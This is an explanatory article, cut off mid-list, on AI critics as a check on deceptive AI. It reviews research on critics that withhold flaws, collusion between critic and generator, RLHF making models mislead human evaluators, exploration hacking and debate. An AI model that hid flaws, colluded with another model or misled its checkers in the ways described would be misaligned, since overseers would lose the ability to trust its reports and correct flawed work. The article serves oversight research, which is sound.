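# AI critics as a check on deceptive AI: hidden flaws, withheld criticism and collusion

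## How AI critics help people check AI work, and three ways they can fail

An AI critic is a model that reads another AI model's output and describes the flaws in it to whoever must judge it. Researchers developed critics as one answer to the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems on tasks where they cannot reliably tell good work from bad. Critics help only if they find the flaws that matter and report them, and they can fail to do either, by mistake or deliberately.

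Developers rely on human judgement both when they train a model and when they use it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that score well. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) says this method is fundamentally limited by people's capacity to evaluate output. If a rater misses a flaw, the flawed output is rewarded as if it were sound. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) warns that, over many rounds, this could teach a model to produce work that seems right to the evaluator but contains the same kinds of flaw again and again.

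Programming is currently the best-documented case of human checking falling behind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written review comment from a human fell from roughly 39% to 21%.

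The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that many defects never lead to a revert, and the company was unusually keen on AI. But the decline in human review does not seem limited to this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review also declined in the public code repositories of 224 organisations with AI projects, both for changes with traceable AI use and for those without it.

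AI critics have also been used in scientific peer review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey conducted after the AAAI-26 conference tried out AI reviews of submitted papers. In the survey, 53.9% of respondents judged the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

### One round of criticism

In this arrangement, a generator produces the output, a critic describes its flaws, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads both and gives a verdict or a reward.

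McAleese and colleagues give a short example. The task asks for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". The generator, a version of ChatGPT, wrote a function that checks whether the path starts with "/safedir", which looks right at a glance. The critic, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to find bugs and named CriticGPT, objected that a user could get round the check with a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) or a directory with a similar name. The judge can confirm the flaw without having thought of it, by noticing that "/safedir_old/passwords" also starts with "/safedir" but lies outside the permitted directory. The judge then gives the answer a low rating or sends it back for repair.

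The round worked because checking a stated objection took less skill than finding it. According to Saunders and colleagues, the key assumption behind the approach is that judging the assistance is easier than judging the original work. OpenAI has used book summaries to make the same point, since a person with summaries of the chapters can assess a summary of the book without reading the whole book. The assumption does not always hold. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a criticism of a climate change plan may depend on an economic forecast that the judge is no better able to assess than the plan.

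### Training a model and reviewing its work

A critic can help train the generator or review the finished generator's outputs. A missed flaw does more harm in training, because the verdict becomes a reward and the generator grows more likely to repeat whatever earned it, whereas a miss in review lets through one bad output. Saunders and colleagues describe a very simple training rule in which the judge counts an answer as good if and only if the critique is not helpful. Under that rule, a critic that fails to state a real flaw directly causes the generator to be rewarded for the flawed answer.

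McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT to improve the ratings used in training. They did not train a generator on the improved ratings because it would have been expensive, so they had to assume that catching more bugs leads to a better model. They note that this assumption could be wrong because critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones.

For finished work the priorities change. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report on the code reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own code and offers to outside developers, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. A check used in training can afford to be over-sensitive, and it can draw on extra information about what the task required. A deployed reviewer that raises many false alarms will annoy developers until they stop using it.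 OpenAI therefore accepted that its reviewer would miss somewhat more, in exchange for comments that developers could trust. The team wanted findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A critic can easily score below zero here for reporting a flaw it only half suspects, and it then does best to leave the flaw out. So even a well-designed and perfectly honest critic will sometimes stay silent about such flaws.

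### Three threats, and the honest errors that resemble them

Here, a model "recognises" a flaw if information about the flaw is available in the model and some test can bring it out, such as a yes-or-no question about whether the answer contains a flaw.

A deceptive generator produces flawed work made to look sound. It doesn't need a plan to do this, because training that rewards whatever passes inspection could produce such a model. An ordinary bug is different because its location doesn't depend on the checker. A single bad output seldom shows whether a flaw is deceptive or ordinary, so a tester has to look for a pattern, such as flaws that become rarer where the checker looks but stay common elsewhere.

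A critic is withholding, also called sandbagging, when it recognises a flaw and deliberately does not report it, or reports it less clearly than it could. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that scans code for vulnerabilities and hides what it finds so that it can exploit it later. The paper distinguishes this from a model that has lost the ability to find vulnerabilities. Besides inability, there are other innocent reasons a critic may not report a flaw. It may have been tuned to raise few false alarms, like OpenAI's reviewer. It may also be able to tell that an answer is bad without being able to explain why, a shortfall researchers call the discrimination-critique gap. Saunders and colleagues compare it to a person who sees at once that a photograph shows a cat but would struggle to explain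 why it is not a dog.

Critics also make the opposite mistake of reporting bugs that do not exist. McAleese and colleagues note that these false alarms can lead people into errors they would otherwise have avoided. False alarms are usually honest errors, but judges learn from them to discount criticism.

Collusion means that a critic recognises a generator's bad output and passes it as acceptable. The two models need not communicate. Two copies of one model could arrive at the same policy separately because they are alike. A colluding critic can also comment on the work while leaving out the serious flaw. In a scenario constructed for *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), researchers told one model to submit code with a security flaw. They told another to write a review that looked thorough but raised only cosmetic points, such as documentation style,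 so a judge who counted comments would have thought the review was good.

Similar models will probably miss some of the same flaws even if neither is inclined to protect the other, so a shared blind spot is different from collusion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers, found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, against 3.4% for pairs of humans. These figures measure what the reviewers noticed, so they only suggest that AI reviewers also overlook the same things. They are still a reason not to treat three agreeing AI reviews as three independent opinions.

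Developers still have a good reason to use closely related models. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to both generate and critique answers, so that any mistake the generator "knows about" should also be available to the critic. OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer also use the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks, but they have no clean way to measure this directly.

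### The chain from a flaw to a verdict

For the arrangement to catch a flaw, three things must happen in turn:

chance of catching a flaw = chance that the critic finds it × chance that it reports what it found × chance that the judge acts on the report.

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the previous step did. In a hypothetical case, if a critic finds 80% of flaws and reports 90% of those, and the judge acts on 80% of the reports, the arrangement catches 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 58%, of flaws. If the same critic reports only 30% of the flaws it finds, the arrangement catches about 19%. A more capable critic or a more careful judge cannot make up for this, because the product can never exceed its smallest factor. Even if the other two steps were perfect, 70% of flaws would get through.

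A deceptive generator lowers the first factor by making flaws hard to find. It can also lower the last factor if its answer persuades the judge to dismiss a valid objection. A critic that withholds flaws it has found lowers the middle factor. Collusion also lowers the middle factor, but perhaps only for one generator's outputs, so a critic could pass every test on other models' work and still hide flaws in its partner's.

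Testers can measure part of the chain by planting flaws in the work, so that they know what the critic should report. The result is the share of flaws the critic finds multiplied by the share of those it reports. A critic that finds 80% of the planted flaws and reports 30% of those will flag 24% of the total, and so will an entirely honest critic that finds only 24%. More training in finding bugs might fix the honest critic, but it wouldn't make the other one more candid. To tell them apart, testers need evidence of what the critic recognised, beyond what it wrote.

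As for the judge's part, Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure only roughly measures the third factor, since some of the ignored comments were presumably wrong. Attention is also a problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study of expert developers in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor issues they found but not the number of serious ones.

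### What a critic's silence is worth

A judge can check a criticism but has nothing to check when the critic stays silent. Silence is evidence that the work is sound only to the extent that the critic would point out a flaw if there were one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of a generator's outputs are flawed. An honest critic flags 80% of the flawed outputs (finding and reporting taken together) and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. Another critic behaves identically on sound outputs but never reports this kind of flaw. Out of 1,000 outputs, 200 are flawed and 800 are sound, and the two critics leave the judge with the following:

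| | Honest critic | Critic that never reports the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs with no flag | 40 | 200 |
| Sound outputs with no flag | 720 | 720 |
| All outputs with no flag | 760 | 920 |
| Chance of a flaw after silence | about 5% | about 22% |

In general, if *f* is the share of flawed outputs, *r* the share of flawed outputs that the critic flags and *a* the share of sound outputs that it flags by mistake, then

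P(flaw | silence) = *f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)].

If the honest critic doesn't flag an output, the chance that it is flawed falls from 20% to about 5%. If the other critic doesn't flag it, the chance rises slightly, to 22%, because false alarms remove some sound outputs from the unflagged group. The judge believes this critic is honest and so still puts the chance at 5%. If the judge accepts every unflagged output, 200 flawed outputs get through instead of 40.

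A critic this extreme might be detected, since it flags only 8% of all outputs, fewer than an honest critic would flag by mistake if every output were sound. Partial withholding is harder to notice. If the critic flags 40% of the flawed outputs, it flags 160 outputs in all, where an honest critic would flag 240, and about 14% of the outputs it doesn't flag are flawed. A judge who knows the honest critic's error rates, but not the true share of flawed outputs, would infer from the 160 flags that the generator errs about 9% of the time, and so would mistake the withheld criticism for an improvement in the generator.

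These calculations don't account for how a critic's silence affects the judge's own effort. In a survey of developers for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% worried that overreliance on AI was leading to shallower review, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Where that happens, people are also less likely to catch a flaw that the critic leaves out.

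Researchers disagree about how well AI critics can withstand these failures. Some expect critics to keep pace with deception, because models that get better at producing convincing answers also get better at criticising them. Jan Leike, a co-author of both OpenAI studies of critics, was hopeful about this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), because assisting human evaluators had turned out to be easier than he expected. Others rely on competition between AI systems, as in debate, and would reward critics for exposing the generator's flaws to keep them honest. Sceptics argue that when a critic nobody can trust reports no flaws, this doesn't show that the work is sound, however useful the critic has been in the past.

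## The case that critics can keep up with deceptive generators

People who expect critics to keep up with deceptive generators usually start from the premise that a stated flaw is easier to confirm than to find. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) treats this as one instance of a general rule that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe something similar about a large class of formal problems (the conjecture that P does not equal NP), where a proposed solution is quick to check but finding one seems to need a long search. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* extends the rule to academic research, using figures from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate review committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Their agreement doesn't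 show that the decisions were correct, since a misleading paper could fool both committees.

Saunders and colleagues put the argument in terms of complexity theory. They treat the judge as a computer with limited time and the models as computers with no such limit. A judge working alone can only reward answers in which the judge finds no flaw. With a critic, the judge can look for

an answer *a* such that, for every critique *c*, the judge does not accept *c* as a real flaw in *a*.

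The critic now searches for possible objections, and the judge only has to decide whether a given objection is right. In theory, this lets a limited judge supervise harder problems than the judge could check alone. But a real critic can't try every critique, so "for every" covers only the critiques it tries, and it will miss a well-hidden flaw.

The argument therefore also needs a critic about as capable as the generator. If one model does both jobs, as in the work of Saunders and colleagues, then on this view the generator can't get better at concealment without the critic gaining the same knowledge. Leike expects people with such a critic to keep an advantage over a similarly capable generator as long as evaluation remains easier than generation.

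One objection is that some claims are hard to refute. Suppose the generator writes code that relies on some very large number being prime. To refute this, a critic might have to find a divisor, which could take far more computation than anyone has. Leike proposes putting the burden of proof on the generator. The critic points out that the code comes with no evidence that the number is prime, and the judge rejects the code, whether the generator was lying or had a correct hunch. This means that some good work is discarded. The rule also seems easier to apply to one conspicuous claim than to a long program full of small unstated assumptions, where a critic that objected to each would overwhelm the judge.

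Leike himself lists exceptions. Writing your own signature, for instance, is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. More importantly for deception, he concedes in the same essay that work designed to defeat an evaluator may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it when reading the training code. The reviewer also cannot safely run suspect code to see what it does. Leike thinks it could be easier in such cases to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the hidden flaw. Ordinary bugs are therefore a poor test of his argument, and experiments with deliberately hidden flaws are more informative.

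### Help with flaws that people had hidden

Saunders and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2022, using GPT-3-style models. The task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Some summaries came from their best model, some from people doing the task honestly, and some from the same people trying to mislead readers. For the misleading summaries, people were told to write something clearly wrong that readers would take a long time to recognise as an error, perhaps by contradicting a detail the passage only implied or by leaving out an important point that was easy to overlook.

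Paid labellers then wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could. Half worked alone, while the others saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt any of them with a click. No labeller saw the same passage twice. For the misleading summaries, the person who had hidden the flaw checked whether the labellers found it and judged whether their other criticisms were valid.

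| Summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw | Labellers alone | Labellers with eight model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

If labellers had been accepting whatever the model offered, the share of valid criticisms (bottom row) should have dropped, but it barely changed. Help from the critic also made labellers more critical of the model's own summaries. Labellers working alone criticised 54% of these summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average, while labellers with help criticised 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Most of the extra criticisms concerned minor faults, though the number of major and critical ones also rose.

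This is evidence that a critic can help people find deliberately hidden flaws, but labellers who had the critiques still missed more than half of them. Each of the two detection rates is also uncertain by about 5 percentage points. The task was easy, taking people at most about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the benefit might not carry over to tasks that people find difficult.

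It is also unclear how well the flaws were hidden. When Leike presented these results in his 2023 talk, an audience member asked whether the chart implied that the "subtle" flaws were less subtle than the ones in the AI's own summaries. Leike agreed that people may insert flaws that aren't difficult to find. Someone writing a misleading summary has to guess what a reader will miss, whereas a model in training can make thousands of attempts and learn from which ones succeed.

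### Whether critics improve faster than generators

Saunders and colleagues trained five models of increasing capability to see whether critics keep pace with generators. Each model wrote summaries and then criticised them, and labellers judged whether the criticism was helpful.

More capable models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries, and in more than 30% of the best models'. But the models' critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise, so a better model was more likely to write a helpful critique of its own flawed summaries. This is the paper's most direct evidence that critics can keep up with generators.

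Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. They repeated the test on four artificial tasks with known answers: adding six-digit numbers, satisfying a logical formula, putting words in alphabetical order and answering questions about a text. The results were broadly similar but less clear. On summaries, the discrimination-critique gap also stayed about the same as the models grew more capable. Because labellers decided which summaries were flawed and which critiques were helpful, the experiment couldn't count flaws that people failed to recognise even after someone pointed them out.

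The models in this experiment had learned by imitating human examples, and nothing in their training rewarded a summary for getting past a checker. The better models' summaries were presumably harder to fault mainly because they were better summaries, rather than because they were deceptive. Saunders and colleagues say they don't know whether the trend would hold if the generator and the critic were both trained with reinforcement learning.

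### CriticGPT and bugs that slipped past a critic

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, though only for the critic. They built CriticGPT mostly from code that ChatGPT had written for users and that contractors had then sabotaged. The procedure ran as follows:

1. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, and wrote an explanation of it as if they had caught it in code review.
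2. The contractor ran an existing AI critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compared three AI critiques with their own explanation of the bug. They rated each on whether it caught the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented bugs.
4. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these preferences, and then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
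5. For each new piece of code, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one by its predicted score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus caught more bugs but also produced more false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues say the second step made the bugs noticeably subtler, even though they didn't enforce it strictly. The step was still easy to pass, so contractors could have submitted many bugs that the critic would usually have found. If a critic catches a certain bug 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it misses the bug at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

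CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues attributed most of the difference to people making fewer comments and not knowing particular software libraries. They estimated that without the special training, OpenAI would have needed a model with about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT at catching these bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, which tend to be easier and less severe, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

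The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a human rater had marked as flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but it is useful to flag answers for a second look when people have already passed them.

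In the paper's appendix, however, McAleese and colleagues report that before they added the search step, CriticGPT did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones and had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Training on planted flaws thus teaches a critic to look for the kinds of flaw that people think to plant, so a deceptive generator would have an incentive to use other kinds.

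### What people and critics achieved together

McAleese and colleagues also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and raters preferred the teams' critiques 60.4% of the time. The teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone, but their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. People mainly removed bad comments, and less often added something the critic had missed.

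A more comprehensive critique doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. In the one direct test of accuracy, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The team used difficult programming-competition problems, where test suites could establish the right answer. Contractors saw a correct and an incorrect solution and had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running the code.

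McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation. They had to sample many solutions from the generator to obtain suitable pairs, but they gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. If they are right, a critic as capable as the generator can still lose because it searches less. A deceptive generator could gain a similar advantage in training by trying many versions of a flawed answer and keeping those the critic failed to catch. The test used only one early critic, and the team did not study in depth whether more attempts would have helped.

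### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

The flaws in these experiments came from people or from ordinary errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* had warned that training on human feedback could be another source. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model misleading without any instruction to deceive.

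Wen and colleagues used two small models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The reward for answers came from a model of human ratings, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. To set the reward for programs, the researchers first watched their evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests. They imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Then 35 evaluators judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 computing and engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

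| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent as long on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, and slightly longer on programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The imperfect reward seems to be responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

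After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote incorrect programs that still passed the three to five unseen tests that evaluators made up on the spot. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. The later programs also had fewer helper functions, more tangled logic and fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. Flaws became rarer where the checkers looked but stayed common elsewhere, as one would expect from a deceptive generator.

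No critic took part, so the experiment doesn't show that one would have failed. A critic seems well suited to catching some of these tricks. Given the passage, it could report that a quotation isn't there, and an evaluator could confirm this in seconds. Tangled code would probably be harder to check for both the critic and the evaluator.

But the results raise a problem for the idea that a critic will recognise whatever the generator recognises. If training simply favours wrong answers that happen to convince people, the generator may have no internal record that they are wrong, and the critic would have no such knowledge to draw on. Wen and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this using a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal activations. The same type of probe had identified a backdoored model's bad outputs almost perfectly, but on their own trained model it did little better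 than guessing. The probe may just have been too crude. Even so, the method's success on bad behaviour that researchers had put in deliberately did not carry over to behaviour that emerged from training.

### Code reviewers in 2025 and 2026

The models in these early experiments were far weaker than current ones, and their critics had access to little beyond a single answer. Trębacz and colleagues considered CriticGPT's design unsuitable for practical use. OpenAI's newer reviewer can read the whole code repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 found more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further.

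They also found good evidence that checking can take less compute than generating. Even when the reviewer used only a small fraction of the generator's tokens, it found a large share of the known serious issues in OpenAI's code. However, those issues came from comments that an earlier AI reviewer had made and people had confirmed. The test therefore left out any flaw that the earlier reviewer had missed, and it was most likely to miss well-hidden ones.

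The reviewer did somewhat worse on code written by AI. It commented on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes. It also found fewer of the known issues in AI-written code, and its performance on that code fell more steeply when it had less computation. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code. That is a fair reading, since the difference is small and could have an innocent explanation, such as the agent having already fixed its easier bugs. But the generator and reviewer are the same underlying model, so if shared knowledge gave the reviewer a large advantage, one might have expected it to do better on the generator's code.

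The team compares how often the reviewer finds actionable problems in AI-written and human-written changes, to check whether the generator is learning to evade review. But if the reviewer finds fewer problems, the generator could be writing better code or hiding its flaws better.

Tests with planted flaws avoid this ambiguity. Vaughan (2026) describes a workshop paper by Thomas Winninger in which a small reviewer model inspected a Python codebase containing eleven deliberately inserted backdoors. It found six of them (54.5%). When Winninger imposed strict coding constraints and gave the model a simple documentation tool, it found ten (90.9%). Eleven backdoors in one codebase are too few to establish a reliable rate, but the size of the improvement is interesting because the reviewer model hadn't changed. Wen and colleagues had seen training push programs towards tangled code that people struggled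 to check, and coding rules that forbid such code may leave a generator fewer places to hide a flaw.

Alibaba's Qwen team disputes the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for code. According to Vaughan (2026), the team's June 2026 paper, *The Verification Horizon*, argues that reliably verifying that an AI agent's code does what the user intended has become harder than producing the code. This conflicts with Leike's principle in its broad form, but less obviously with the narrower claim that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. A critic makes it easier to show that a program is wrong, because one failing input is enough to prove it. No single input can prove that the program is right, so a critic helps show that only if it would have found the flaws that matter.

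Even confirming a stated flaw can take a lot of work. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz said that experienced engineers hired to assess the reviewer's comments found it very hard to tell whether the comments were correct, because the code wasn't their own. Several times, she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour of digging that it was right, so a judge with ten minutes would have dismissed a valid criticism.

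Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, has become more optimistic about alignment overall. But in *Alignment is not solved*, he reports little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which are difficult and have no clear right answer. His team devoted much of its scalable oversight research to these tasks in 2025. It doesn't know why progress has been limited, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques have little to add.

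## The case for rewarding critics and generators against each other

A critic that can find a flaw may still have no reason to report it. Some researchers try to give it one by making the critic and generator compete. When the judge agrees that a flaw is real, the critic gains the reward that the generator loses. If this works, developers don't need to know whether the critic wants to help them.

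In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method of this kind. Two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie and win.

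In one example from Irving and colleagues, two models debate where to go on holiday, one choosing Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can settle the debate by checking that one fact, without comparing beaches or weather. They argue that a single line of argument is enough if both models play well, since each will have targeted the other's weakest point. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can tell which of two experts won by counting the score, without understanding their moves.

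In theory, rewarding critics and generators against each other greatly extends what a judge can supervise. A judge who can only check a finished answer can handle problems in the class NP. With many rounds of debate and perfect play by both sides, the same judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger.

The shortest version of debate has a single critique, an arrangement Saunders and colleagues later studied. This saves the judge time, but the generator can't reply to a misleading objection, so the judge has to recognize that it's misleading without help.

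Irving and colleagues tested debate only in a very simple setting without language. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a lying player took turns choosing them. The players couldn't lie about a pixel's colour, so the lying player had far less freedom than a model that writes text.

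### When reporting a flaw pays

A small example with invented numbers shows when a reward is large enough. Suppose a critic has found a flaw. The judge would accept a report of it with chance *p*, an accepted report pays the critic *R*, and covering for the generator is worth *c* to the critic. If the critic weighs these against each other, it reports the flaw only when

*pR* > *c*.

With *R* = 10 and *c* = 4, the critic reports a flaw that the judge would accept 80% of the time, because the expected reward is 8, which is more than *c*. If the generator disguises the flaw so that the judge would accept it only 30% of the time, the expected reward falls to 3 and the critic stays silent. Doubling *R* would raise the expected reward to 6, and the critic would report the flaw again. But developers can't observe *c*, so they can't be sure that any particular reward is high enough.

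Penalties for false alarms make the problem worse and can silence even an honest critic. At *p* = 0.6, a report is worth 6 without a penalty but only 2 if the critic loses 10 for a rejected report, so the critic now stays silent. Debate avoids this by penalizing silence too. The critic loses whenever the judge accepts the generator's answer, so a failed objection is no worse for it than silence. But the critic then also has a reason to object to sound work, and the judge has to reject those objections.

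Training can favour reporting whatever the critic prefers, because *c* is not part of the reward. Suppose the critic currently reports the flaws it finds with probability π, and silence earns nothing. A basic reinforcement learning update raises the log-odds of reporting in proportion to

π(1 − π)*pR*.

As long as the critic sometimes reports and the judge sometimes agrees, this is positive, and reporting becomes more common. The increase can be slow at first, because a critic that reports 1% of the time gets a push only about 4% as strong as one that reports half the time. If the critic never reports, the push is zero, and a model could exploit this by deliberately avoiding the behaviour that training would reward (exploration hacking). Even successful training only changes how the critic behaves under these rewards, and *c* could matter again once the critic expects no reward for reporting.

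### What the equilibrium argument assumes

The formal argument is about equilibria, states in which neither model can do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of debate, both models tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Whether they do depends on the judge, the rewards and the training process.

The judge must be able to settle whatever point the debate ends on. Irving and colleagues imagine two models narrowing their disagreement over a proof thousands of pages long to a single inference. The judge may not know what the terms mean, but might still see whether the conclusion follows. But Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. If judges consistently make this mistake, both models will learn to exploit it, and the competition will reward misleading arguments.

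The rewards must also stay opposed from one episode to the next. Players in many repeated games can both gain by cooperating, but this isn't possible in a zero-sum game, because a critic that stays silent in one episode in return for a favour in a later one gives up as much as it receives. Irving and colleagues therefore argue that remembering earlier debates doesn't change the best strategy. They warn against rewarding both models when both appear honest, which seems safer, because the models could then collude by telling consistent lies. A model might also tamper with the software so that both sides always win.

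This reasoning assumes that each model cares only about its own score. If one model plays both roles and cares about their combined score, that score is zero whether or not the critic reports the flaw. Any wish to protect the generator would then be enough to stop the critic from reporting the flaw.

Finally, training has to reach the equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models become honest and then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. A model that starts lying again can then win for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents this, but is not guaranteed to.

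### Debate with weak judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, using weaker language models in place of human judges. They compared it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Judges were more accurate with debate on every task when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, but this is an easy baseline to beat. Judges were also more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks, debate gave a small advantage or none over judges answering alone.

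The result more relevant to deceptive generators came from letting the model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, where the model argued alone, judges were equally convinced by correct and incorrect choices. When the model faced an opponent, judges were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice but much more likely to reject an incorrect one.

Kenton and colleagues couldn't test whether the incentive itself works because they didn't train the debaters, but later researchers did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that this training made judges more accurate, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters with a weaker judge whose weights stayed fixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the reward labels that weak judges give with and without a debate. There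 is also evidence of the weakness Irving and colleagues feared. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), one group's debate training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Prover-verifier games

Another approach trains the checker and the generator in alternation. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. They call the generator a prover. Their verifier is a smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct, so it acts as a judge and doesn't describe flaws as a critic would. Each round had three steps:

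1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from earlier generators and an answer key.
2. They prompted the generator to be either helpful or "sneaky" and trained it with reinforcement learning. The helpful role earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it.
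3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, then restarted both models from their original weights for the next round.

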